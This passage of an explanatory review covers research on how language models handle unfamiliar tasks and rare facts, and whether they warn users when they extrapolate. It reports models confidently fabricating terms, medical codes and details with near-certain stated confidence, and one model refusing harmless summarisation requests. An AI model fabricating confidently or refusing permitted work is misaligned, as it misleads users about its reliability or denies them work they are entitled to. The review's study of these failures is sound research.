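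The researchers trained networks of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had seen. The main tasks combined two operations on short strings of letters. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A P P L becomes N C C Y. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so A P P L becomes P P L A. To rotate and then shift A P P L, a network should write N C C Y as its intermediate step and C C Y N as its answer.

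The network got everything right when the test used the same combination of operations as the training data, but when it had to combine familiar operations in a new way, it got both the steps and the answer right in only 0.01 per cent of cases. The table shows results for the steps and the answer separately, and includes tests with a third operation that reverses the string.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct intermediate step | Correct answer |
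|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–reverse, reverse–shift, shift–shift | Reverse–reverse | 100% | 9.19% |
| Shift–reverse | Reverse–shift | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the network has to rotate A P P L twice, which returns it to A P P L. It correctly writes N C C Y as the first step, but then treats the task like the most similar one in its training data, rotate and shift, which would give C C Y N.

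In the second row, the network has to shift and then rotate. It uses the order it learned instead, so its intermediate step is N C C Y rather than P P L A. The answer is still right because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. The order does matter for shifting and reversing, and in the last row the network gets the answer wrong as well. Neither a correct step nor a correct answer showed that the other was correct.

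Changes in length and format caused similar failures. Networks trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. A stray token in the question also lowered accuracy, particularly if it fell among the letters or the names of the operations. But a network could quickly learn unfamiliar combinations if they made up as little as 0.015 per cent of its training data.

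Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the test:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term

Here B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures how much the test and training distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound guarantees good performance when Δ is small. Once Δ reaches a half, the right-hand side is at least B, so the bound rules nothing out. It therefore allows models to fail far from their training data but does not predict that they will, and the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

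These networks may not represent large language models. Training a network on only a few combinations of two operations does little to make it learn each operation as a separate, reusable part. Commercial models, by contrast, are trained on rotation, reversal and thousands of other procedures in many combinations, lengths and formats. To partly address this, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same tasks and found similar trends. But the fine-tuning data were just as narrow, so the larger models may also have learned only the combinations in that data. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks may not capture the variety of natural language.

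*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in a more realistic experiment. Models had to calculate the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks. Suppose that chopping vegetables takes 20 minutes, heating the oven takes 30, and baking takes 40 but can't start until both are done. With enough cooks, the meal takes 70 minutes, because chopping and heating can happen at the same time. The researchers wrote the same kind of problem in ordinary English, as a graph and as computer code.

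Models that learned the procedure in graphs or code did not reliably use it in English. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on graphs added up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for the meal. It did much better when the researchers trained it on graphs first and then on English, solving 78.2 per cent of the English problems. It solved 69.8 per cent after the same amount of training on English alone, and 43.1 per cent when English came first.

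Lin and colleagues also found that, after the two-stage training, success on a test problem correlated slightly more with its similarity to one of the closest training problems (0.265) than with the number of similar training problems (0.245). They take this as a sign of analogy, but the difference is small and both correlations are weak.

### Games that no model has seen

Tests on the strongest current models give different results. The ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles written to be easy for people and new to machines. In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out what change links each pair and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But a high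 score does not always require a large model with broad knowledge, since a specialised network with only 7 million parameters has reached 45 per cent.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with interactive environments that work like small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the plan for hundreds of them, none of which had appeared before. A player has to discover how a game works and what its goal is, and then reach the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring, which compares the number of actions that a model and a human baseline need to finish each level:

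level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a model needs 100 actions to finish a level and the baseline needs 10, the model scores 1 per cent for that level. The total score is an average across environments, not the share of games that a model finishes. A model that finished every level but took 14 times as many actions as the baseline would score about 0.5 per cent overall.

When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different developers. A harness is the software that presents the game to a model and passes on its actions. If Astra had finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of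 62.7 per cent would mean it took about 1.26 times as many actions as the baseline.

Astra learned to play many of the foundation's new games efficiently, even though their rules and goals differ from its training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail whenever a task departs from their training data. The result does not refute Zhao and colleagues' findings about their own networks, but it counts against applying those findings to every larger model.

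We can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from better transfer. The games were new, but by September developers had known the format for months and could have trained their models on similar games. The harness also changed the score a great deal. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Like the code that counted letters for GPT-4, these features help with a task that supports the reasoning.

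Unlike most questions, a game also gives the player feedback. A model that treats a new game like one it has seen can try a move, watch what happens and drop the comparison if it was wrong. When a model infers a minor author's birthplace from her name, nothing in the conversation corrects it. Success at ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence that a model can learn from feedback than that its first guess by analogy is right.

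None of these experiments measured whether a model warns that a task is unfamiliar. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts actions, so a warning would not improve it. In the letter-string studies, the methods tended to remove any warning. Lewis and Mitchell cut off each response at the bracket that closed the answer, which would have deleted any caveat after it. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), the preprint of the 2025 reply, describes a prompt that told GPT-4 to give only the answer. The version of GPT-4 with code had no such instruction and sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that the pattern was too uncertain. The researchers then reran the puzzle until the model gave an answer.

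## How often are extrapolated answers given without a warning?

No study appears to have measured how often models extrapolate without a warning in ordinary use. A researcher would need to collect a large sample of real conversations, identify which answers the model had inferred, and count how many of those included a warning. Distinguishing inferred answers from recalled ones requires the training text, which is seldom public.

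Researchers have measured related rates rather than this one. Some ask models about things that do not exist, so the model has to invent any specific answer. Others ask for codes that they can check against a complete list, or test whether a model's confidence drops when its answers are wrong. These questions are harder than most of what people ask, so the rates probably overstate how often models extrapolate without a warning in ordinary use. But the tests look for false answers, so they miss extrapolations that are correct. A model that correctly inferred Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her name, without saying that it had done so, would pass all of them.

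Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, report that models asked about rarely mentioned facts often give fluent false answers instead of expressing uncertainty. They also report that post-training can make a model hedge or decline when a question is merely obscure.

### How to make up 60,000 concepts

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) tested 21 models on 62,411 concepts that sound real but should not exist. Of these, 36,901 are terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 are names of things such as festivals, conferences, elections and accidents.

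To create a made-up term, their program first joins pieces of two real words, keeping common prefixes and suffixes whole. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then takes a real term and replaces half of its words with others from a pool of real words and blends, so "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". When the replacement is a real word, the result can look ordinary, as with "levamisole dermatitis", which combines the names of a real drug and a real kind of skin inflammation.

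To make up names, the program collects two- or three-word sequences common in one kind of name, such as "Methods in" for conferences or "Battle for" for historical events. It then adds a rarer word or phrase from the same kind of name to make, for example, "Methods in Intelligent Human" or "Battle for Wagner". Each made-up concept therefore resembles several real ones, and a model can easily treat it like them.

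The researchers then used the Infini-gram index to search for each concept in Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They tried four capitalization patterns and dropped every concept that occurred even once. A count of zero is good evidence that a single blended word such as "Clutterine" is new, but weaker evidence for a phrase such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships". Dolma's text ends in 2023, so people may have coined a few of the concepts since.

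Two English speakers rated a sample of made-up and rare real concepts on five-point scales. They found the made-up terms about as plausible and as specific as the real ones. The made-up names were also about as plausible as the real names, but less specific (2.64 compared with 3.62).

For every concept, the researchers asked each model whether it existed, what it meant, and what date and place belonged to it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided whether each answer abstained. Abstaining included expressing doubt, admitting a lack of knowledge, questioning the premise, asking for context and answering about something similar instead. All other answers counted as fabrications:

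hallucination rate = answers that do not abstain / all answers

Four people, including one author, labelled 120 answers to check the judge, Gemini. Their labels matched Gemini's about as often as they matched one another's. Gemini was also one of the models tested, so it graded some of its own answers.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

The table shows how often seven of the models fabricated answers about a sample of 1,060 made-up terms. GPT-OSS is an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. Its results here are from its lowest effort setting.

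| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low effort) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% | 20.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

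Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 3 per cent of the terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 35 per cent as if they were real when asked what they meant. So for at least 32 per cent of the terms, it expressed doubt when asked whether the term existed but no doubt, or too little, when asked what it meant. For Gemma 3 12B, the figure is at least 54 per cent. People who come across an unfamiliar term are more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists, so the higher rates, from the question about meaning, are closer to what they would get.

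Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the concept exists. That can't be the whole explanation, because a question about a date presupposes this too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made up dates for only 2 per cent of the terms. Jung and Gonen also point out that a question about meaning has more plausible answers than a question about a date.

Analogy may explain part of the difference. A model that has learned about rashes caused by other drugs can infer from the name "levamisole dermatitis" that the condition is a skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The name contains no clue to a year, but Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS still gave dates for more than half of the terms.

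The scoring makes some of these answers look worse than they are. The benchmark treats any information about a made-up concept as a fabrication, but a doctor might accept "a skin inflammation caused by levamisole" as a fair reading of the phrase. Other answers invent details that the phrase doesn't suggest. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave "North Tarrytown train disaster" as another name for it.

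Asking directly whether something exists worked less well for names of events, places and creative works than for terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29.3 per cent of 1,200 made-up names as real when asked directly, and explained 28.6 per cent when asked what they referred to. Asking about existence first would therefore have helped with terms but not with names.

Six widely used open models, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer, answered the questions in the full benchmark. On average, they fabricated answers to 16.2 per cent of questions about existence and 33.4 per cent of questions about meaning. The rate varied widely between models. Over all four kinds of question, it was 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's lower rate may be partly due to a general tendency to abstain, because the models that abstained most on made-up concepts also tended to abstain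 more on common real ones.

An answer can also contain both a warning and made-up information. The researchers read 64 answers that the judge had classed as abstaining, and found specific claims about related things in 23 of them. They checked these claims on the web and found false or made-up information in 11 answers, or 17 per cent of the 64. The suggestion in an answer such as "I know of no such event, but you may be thinking of ..." is therefore worth checking too.

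Many chat products now search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps a model abstain, probably because the search returns nothing. Searching may help less with a rare real term, because it returns a few loosely related pages. Organisations that handle private data also cannot always allow web search.

### Larger, specialised and reasoning models

The largest model in a family does not always give the most warnings. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of made-up names that a model explained fell from 31.0 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9 per cent at 14 billion, then rose to 23.5 per cent at 32 billion. In the Llama family, the model with 70 billion parameters explained 50.9 per cent of the made-up terms, while the one with 8 billion explained 26.4 per cent. Two families are too few to establish a trend.

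Specialist training reduced fabrication in one model and increased it in two others. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, fabricated 47.2 per cent of its answers about made-up medical terms, compared with 90.1 per cent for the general version. BioMistral fabricated 76.0 per cent, compared with 66.8 per cent for the general Mistral model. A legal version of Mistral fabricated 89.7 per cent of its answers about made-up legal terms, compared with 63.8 per cent for the general version.

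The models that reason in writing before answering did well when asked whether a term exists and poorly on the other questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B, for example, accepted 9.4 per cent of the made-up terms as real but explained 67.0 per cent of them. But the study did not test any model both with and without reasoning, so other differences between these models and the rest may explain the results.

More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS. When its effort setting went from low to medium, the share of terms it explained fell from 54.8 to 41.0 per cent, and the share for which it gave a place fell from 72.7 to 43.9 per cent. But these figures cover only finished answers. At medium effort, GPT-OSS often ran out of space while reasoning, and it finished only 24.5 per cent of its answers about place. The rates could have fallen because it ran out of space more often on terms it would have explained. At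 high effort, it finished so few answers that the researchers reported no rates.

### From made-up concepts to rare ones

Few users ask about made-up concepts assembled by a program, but many ask about real but obscure ones. The researchers therefore compared the made-up concepts with rare real ones, which occurred at most 15 times in Dolma, and with common real ones, which occurred at least 500 times.

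Jung and Gonen compared 64 pairs of abstention rates, covering eight models, four kinds of question, and both terms and names. The rate for made-up concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with the rate for common ones. They conclude that made-up concepts can stand in for rare ones in tests, which is useful because nobody needs to look up correct answers for them.

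Abstention rates for made-up and rare concepts can be strongly correlated without being equal. Suppose that, across three kinds of question, a model abstained on 90, 80 and 70 per cent of questions about made-up concepts, and on 50, 40 and 30 per cent of questions about rare ones. The correlation would be perfect, but the model would answer questions about rare concepts far more often. Some of those answers would be right, and the model might have recalled them from one of the few mentions in its training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often it guesses about rare things.

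The comparison also covered how models abstain, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the answers into five kinds. The first three are statements of uncertainty, suggestions that the user meant something with a similar name, and requests for more context. The fourth is a guess at the concept's meaning based on its parts. Such an answer might read, "This seems to combine levamisole, a drug, with dermatitis, so it could mean a skin inflammation caused by that drug."

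These answers extrapolate by analogy and signal it, since a reader can see what the guess rests on. They show that models can write such signals without being specially trained to. The benchmark counts these answers as abstentions, so its headline rates are not inflated by guesses that are flagged as guesses. But the rates also don't distinguish usable guesses with stated grounds from cases where the model declined to answer.

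In the fifth kind, the model declines to give the detail but still treats the concept as real. It might reply that levamisole dermatitis "has no specific date of origin". This counts as abstaining even though it contains no warning, and it could explain some of the low rates for dates. The researchers saw more of these replies for common concepts, where they are often correct. For most models, the mix of the five kinds was similar for made-up and rare concepts.

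### Invented codes for real conditions

Models invent answers about made-up concepts, but they also do so when a correct answer exists. Medical codes make this easy to check. SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for health records, gives every medical concept an identifying number. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and two Claude models to supply these numbers for phrases in hospital discharge summaries, the reports doctors write when a patient goes home.

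In one version of the test, the researchers marked the phrases in advance, so the models only had to provide the codes. A code counted as invented if it was missing from the March 2025 US edition, which was current at the time.

| Model | Invented, out of all codes given | Invented, counting each different code once | Correct, out of all codes given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 29.8% |
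| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 38.8% |

The second column is higher because the models repeated their invented codes less often than their real ones. The first column is the relevant one for someone processing a stack of records, and it shows that roughly one in seven codes from GPT-5.2 did not exist.

Most of the invented codes could not have been valid. Each SNOMED code ends in a check digit, which software calculates from the other digits to catch typing errors. Of the distinct codes that GPT-5.2 gave, 36.9 per cent broke a formatting rule, usually the check-digit rule. The model produced numbers that look like SNOMED codes, much as GPT-J produces nouns that look like English.

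Short names for routine blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell), most often led to invented codes. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with a code from LOINC, a different vocabulary. For MCV it gave 787-2, the correct LOINC code, and also 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Both codes have the same format, so a reader would have to look up the second to see that it is wrong.

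Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. But they measured frequency by running commercial software over 100,000 discharge summaries, which the models were not trained on. A concept can be very common in hospital notes while its code is rare in pretraining text. For example, doctors constantly write "MCV" without its SNOMED number. The study therefore cannot show whether models invent codes more often when those codes are rare in pretraining text. The models did invent codes slightly more often for very specific concepts, which may be a sign that they had seen those codes less.

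The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to relabel the test data. This could affect the column of correct answers but should not affect the columns of invented codes, because anyone can check those against the published edition.

In another version of the test, each model chose from five real codes that a search had retrieved. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and each Claude model invented one. But no model got more than about a fifth of its labels right, so checking that a code exists would catch the invented ones but miss most of the errors.

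These figures measure how often the models invented codes, so they don't show how often the models would have warned a user. The researchers did not measure confidence, and a list of codes has no obvious place for a caveat. The format is itself a problem, because software that passes codes directly into a record would also drop any warning that came with them.

### A stated confidence of 99 out of 100

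If a model's wording gives no warning, a user could still ask how sure it is. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audits the language model that Apple builds into its devices and offers to app developers. The model has about 3 billion parameters, and its answers can reach users without further checks.

On factual questions from two public test sets, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. This confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.471). The expected calibration error was 70.1 points. When nearly all the confidence scores are the same, this error is the gap between that score and the model's accuracy, so the accuracy here must have been about 29 per cent.

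Strict marking may have made the model look worse than it is. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capital letters, so a correct answer worded differently counted as wrong. More lenient marking would narrow the 70-point gap, but it would be unlikely to make the confidence scores useful, because they barely vary.

The researchers also asked 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. The model declined to answer or challenged the premise in 30.9 per cent of cases. In the other 69.1 per cent, it accepted the premise and always gave a confidence of at least 80.

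They compared it with three open models of similar size.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | False premises answered confidently |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 0.47 | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.52 | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 0.50 | 7.3% |

Stated confidence was equally uninformative in all four models, but they differed by a factor of nine in how often they confidently answered questions with a false premise. Ministral usually declined or objected to questions it should not answer, even though its stated confidence in its factual answers did not indicate which were right. Finding both the similarity and the difference between models required testing abstention as well as stated confidence. The comparison is not exact, because the open models ran on a server and Apple's model ran on a laptop, with different software.

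Apple's model refused to summarise 18.4 per cent of 310 harmless texts, such as emails and news items, while the other three models refused none. But it declined only one of the 150 ordinary questions included as a control. Its refusals seem to depend more on the kind of task than on whether it can answer correctly.

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot the errors among 3,019 answers that the model had given with high confidence. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific detail and the stated confidence itself. A classifier trained on all 15 features separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.548. The AUROC was 0.542 for Gemma, 0.591 for Llama and 0.641 for Ministral, so the wording of an answer was at most a weak guide to whether it was right.

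The answers in this test were short, and the researchers used an optional setting that forces the model's output into a fixed structure, which leaves little room to hedge. The result therefore describes what users would see in apps that use the same setting, but it doesn't show that the model would leave out hedges in a longer, free-form answer. When the researchers tested stated confidence again in free-form answers, it remained close to 99.

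### Are models more confident when they fabricate?

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (March 2026) make the stronger claim that models are most confident precisely when they fabricate. They asked four open models, from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, how confident they were in their answers, and report AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. If these figures compare right answers with wrong ones, the wrong answer had the higher confidence in about two thirds of pairs, and low confidence would be a better sign of a right answer than high confidence.

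The paper does not give enough detail to support this. It has no table of the confidence scores and explains little about how the researchers obtained them. The only AUROC calculation it describes separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as what is in the next room or what an invented researcher discovered. This differs from separating right answers from wrong ones, because a model can respond correctly to an unanswerable question by declining to answer it. If a model replies "nobody could know that" and reports high confidence in that reply, it is behaving well, but its high confidence would push the AUROC below 0.5.

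Such replies were probably common. In the paper's main experiment, each model answered 100 questions of each type, and 75.8 per cent of all responses were acceptable. Even if the models got every answerable question right, at least half of their responses to the unanswerable ones must have been acceptable. The paper does not make clear whether the confidence scores come from the same questions, so the apparent inversion could consist largely of confident, correct refusals.

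The paper is also inconsistent about token probabilities. It measures their entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. One caption describes high entropy for plausible fabrications, while another describes lower entropy for fabricated answers than for factual ones. In the same year, the Apple audit found an AUROC of 0.471 on a much larger set of questions, which suggests that stated confidence is uninformative about whether an answer is right, rather than higher for wrong answers.

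Mason and Anand also offer a proof that no model can be fully honest if its answer depends only on the question. Their example asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and honesty requires the model to report its conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. In world B there is no such study, and the model has to abstain with the same probability. If the model behaves identically in both worlds, the two probabilities must fit into a total of 1:

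2(1 − ε) ≤ 1

This is impossible when ε is less than a half. The proof is valid, but its assumption is unrealistic. A model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as on the question, and if the study exists, there would usually be text about it. The assumption is reasonable only if the study left no trace in the training data. Even then, whether or not the study exists, a model could honestly reply that it has no record of it and is guessing from similar studies. The proof leaves out such replies because it allows a model only to answer or to abstain.

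### Arithmetic problems with typing errors

Models generate their stated confidence as text, so it might fail where token probabilities succeed. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tested token probabilities on school mathematics problems after swapping letters within the questions. The swaps make the spelling unlike most training text while keeping the content familiar.

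Their main subject is a diffusion language model. Instead of adding one token after another, a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, beginning with those it is most certain about. For both this type and ordinary language models, the researchers calculated confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities κ₁ to κₙ of the n tokens in the answer:

confidence = (κ₁ × κ₂ × … × κₙ)^(1/n)

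If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6, their geometric mean is 0.87, so a single less probable token lowers the score noticeably.

LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, solved 56.0 per cent of 400 problems when the text was clean and 37.3 per cent when it contained errors. Its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. On the corrupted problems, its average confidence was just 0.0022 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a difference too small for users to act on even if the software displayed it.

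The table shows how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones for two diffusion models and two ordinary ones.

| Model | Type | AUROC, clean text | AUROC, corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| DREAM 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 0.624 | 0.612 |

On text with errors, both ordinary models ranked their answers by confidence better than both diffusion models did. Even so, Llama's score of 0.628 means that a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one in more than a third of pairs. On clean text, Qwen did worse than LLaDA, so ordinary models had the advantage in this study only on corrupted text.

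One figure in the study makes the difference look far larger. On corrupted problems, LLaDA's confidence was above 0.95 for 99.2 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with only 2.2 per cent for Llama 3. Yadav and colleagues show that this gap is mostly due to the scale of the scores. When they applied a standard adjustment that lowers all the scores without changing their order, LLaDA's share fell to 0.4 per cent and the AUROC stayed the same. The two types of model also record their probabilities differently. A diffusion model fills in a blank when it is more certain there than elsewhere, which tends to make the recorded scores high.

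Four models are too few to show that diffusion models in general give less warning, and typing errors are only one way a question can depart from the training data. A simple classifier could use LLaDA's hidden states to tell corrupted questions from clean ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.996 to 0.997 out of 1, but the errors lowered the confidence attached to LLaDA's answers by less than one hundredth.

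## Does a model register that it is extrapolating, and why do its words not show it?

LLaDA's hidden states differed clearly between misspelled and clean mathematics problems, but its confidence hardly changed. A model might likewise compute its answer differently when it infers Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her name than when it recalls the fact, yet write "Sweden" both times. Researchers have looked for such differences inside models and for reasons the answers don't show them.

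### Separating recall from guesswork

Comparing recall with inference requires examples of each. Earlier studies of where models store facts assumed that a model had recalled any fact it completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 correct completions from such studies. They judged that 510 probably relied on surface cues, and that the model was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the facts.

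They therefore developed PRISM, a procedure that sorts completions with three tests:

- Does the completion state a fact? After "was born in", a place name passes and "the" fails.
- Is it stable? It has to be among the model's three most probable completions for at least five rewordings of the prompt.
- Can a surface cue explain it? The cue may be a Swedish-sounding name, a word that the subject shares with the answer, or a phrase that favours one answer for everybody. For example, a model may continue "was born in" with "London" whatever the name.

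| Category | States a fact | Stable across rewordings | Explained by a surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | No | – | – |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – |
| Heuristics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | No |

For the heuristics category, the researchers used invented names, so a model could not have memorised anything about them. For exact recall, they accepted only correct completions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages had enough views that the model had probably memorised the fact.

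The researchers built a separate set of examples for GPT-2 XL and each of two Llama 2 models, and studied them with causal tracing. This method corrupts the model's representation of the subject's name, which makes the answer less probable. It then restores the original values at one position and layer at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability returns. It can also separately test a layer's attention and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own.

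Exact recall depended most on the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name, where earlier work had located the memory for facts. Guesswork and generic text depended more on the late layers at the last token of the prompt. No position stood out for heuristics. When the researchers mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the averages still looked like exact recall, so an average can hide that about two thirds of the examples are something else.

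In another experiment, Saynova and colleagues stopped the last token from drawing information from the subject's name. The answer's probability fell by about 80 per cent for exact recall and 40 per cent for guesswork, but hardly at all for heuristics. The heuristics result is surprising if the model infers those answers from the name. However, the category mixes inferences from names with completions that depend only on the prompt's wording, so its average does not describe extrapolation by analogy alone.

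A small classifier sorted examples into the four categories from their causal-tracing results with 72 to 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This suggests that models compute recalled and inferred answers differently. However, the classifier may partly have relied on differences in the text, which would inflate its accuracy somewhat. The heuristics examples use invented names, the exact-recall examples use real ones, and the generic text comes from Wikipedia. The models are also old and small by current standards.

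### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a simpler signal, one that shows whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2, an open model, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

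To find the signal, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each direction d is a feature, and a is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. The constant b is the same for all texts. The researchers measured how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and took the difference:

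separation score = share of known names with the feature active − share of unknown names with it active

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on known names such as "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". Another, with the opposite pattern, was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". Features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

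The researchers then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of Gemma 2 by adding a multiple of d to the hidden state. Boosting the feature for unknown names made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing that direction from its weights made refusals much rarer. The unmodified model declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer after the researchers boosted the feature for known names. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in a Llama model.

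Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot. They suggest that chat training used this existing signal for refusals rather than creating a new one. The signal already affected how the base model retrieved facts. Boosting the feature for unknown names made later layers attend less to the name, which reduced their access to stored facts.

The same features had much less influence on what the model wrote about its own knowledge. The researchers asked, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." For unknown names, the model leaned towards "yes", and changing the features shifted its preference only slightly. A signal that strongly affects whether a model refuses can therefore have little effect on its answer when a user asks directly whether it knows something.

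They also found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as the cause of a fire that "remains under investigation". The researchers had excluded every question the model refused, so this signal of doubt appeared on questions it answered.

These signals reflect familiarity or doubt, and neither kind shows whether the model recalled its answer. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have guessed some of the facts they used to classify a name as known. For example, a model would meet their standard for knowing a person if it guessed from her Swedish name that she was born in Sweden and spoke Swedish.

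### A refusal that familiarity switches off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. By default, a circuit (a set of connected features) favours saying "I don't know". When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress this circuit, so the model can answer.

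Lindsey and colleagues suggest that many made-up answers occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model hasn't learned the fact requested. For example, a model might have learned a lot about Tove Jansson's books but nothing about her first school. Because her name is familiar, the model might answer a question about the school by naming a plausible one in Helsinki.

The mechanism would explain why a model can decline a question about an unknown person but make up a detail about a famous one. It would also apply to extrapolations that turn out to be correct. Lindgren's name would suppress the refusal whether the model had stored her birthplace or only associated her name with Sweden, because the suppression depends on familiarity with the person rather than with the particular fact. The evidence comes from one commercial model, but it fits what Ferrando and colleagues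 found in smaller open models.

### Right answers inside models that answer wrongly

A model can also compute evidence for the right answer and then write a different one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studied this in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When a model failed, the researchers tried to decode the first token of the right answer from its middle layers. They counted the answer as readable if it outscored every competitor in a set of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. With eight competitors, the right answer would score highest by chance about one time in nine.

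They used three decoding methods, plus a control in which they trained the third method on random labels. The ranges cover the eight models.

| Decoding method | Failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own final step, applied early | 23.2–41.8% |
| The same step after a fitted translation | 33.3–42.5% |
| A trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| The probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |

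All three methods did better than chance, but their results often differed on which answers were readable. The answer was readable by all three in only 9.8 to 16.0 per cent of failures.

Whether the model writes the right token depends on the gap between its score and that of its strongest rival:

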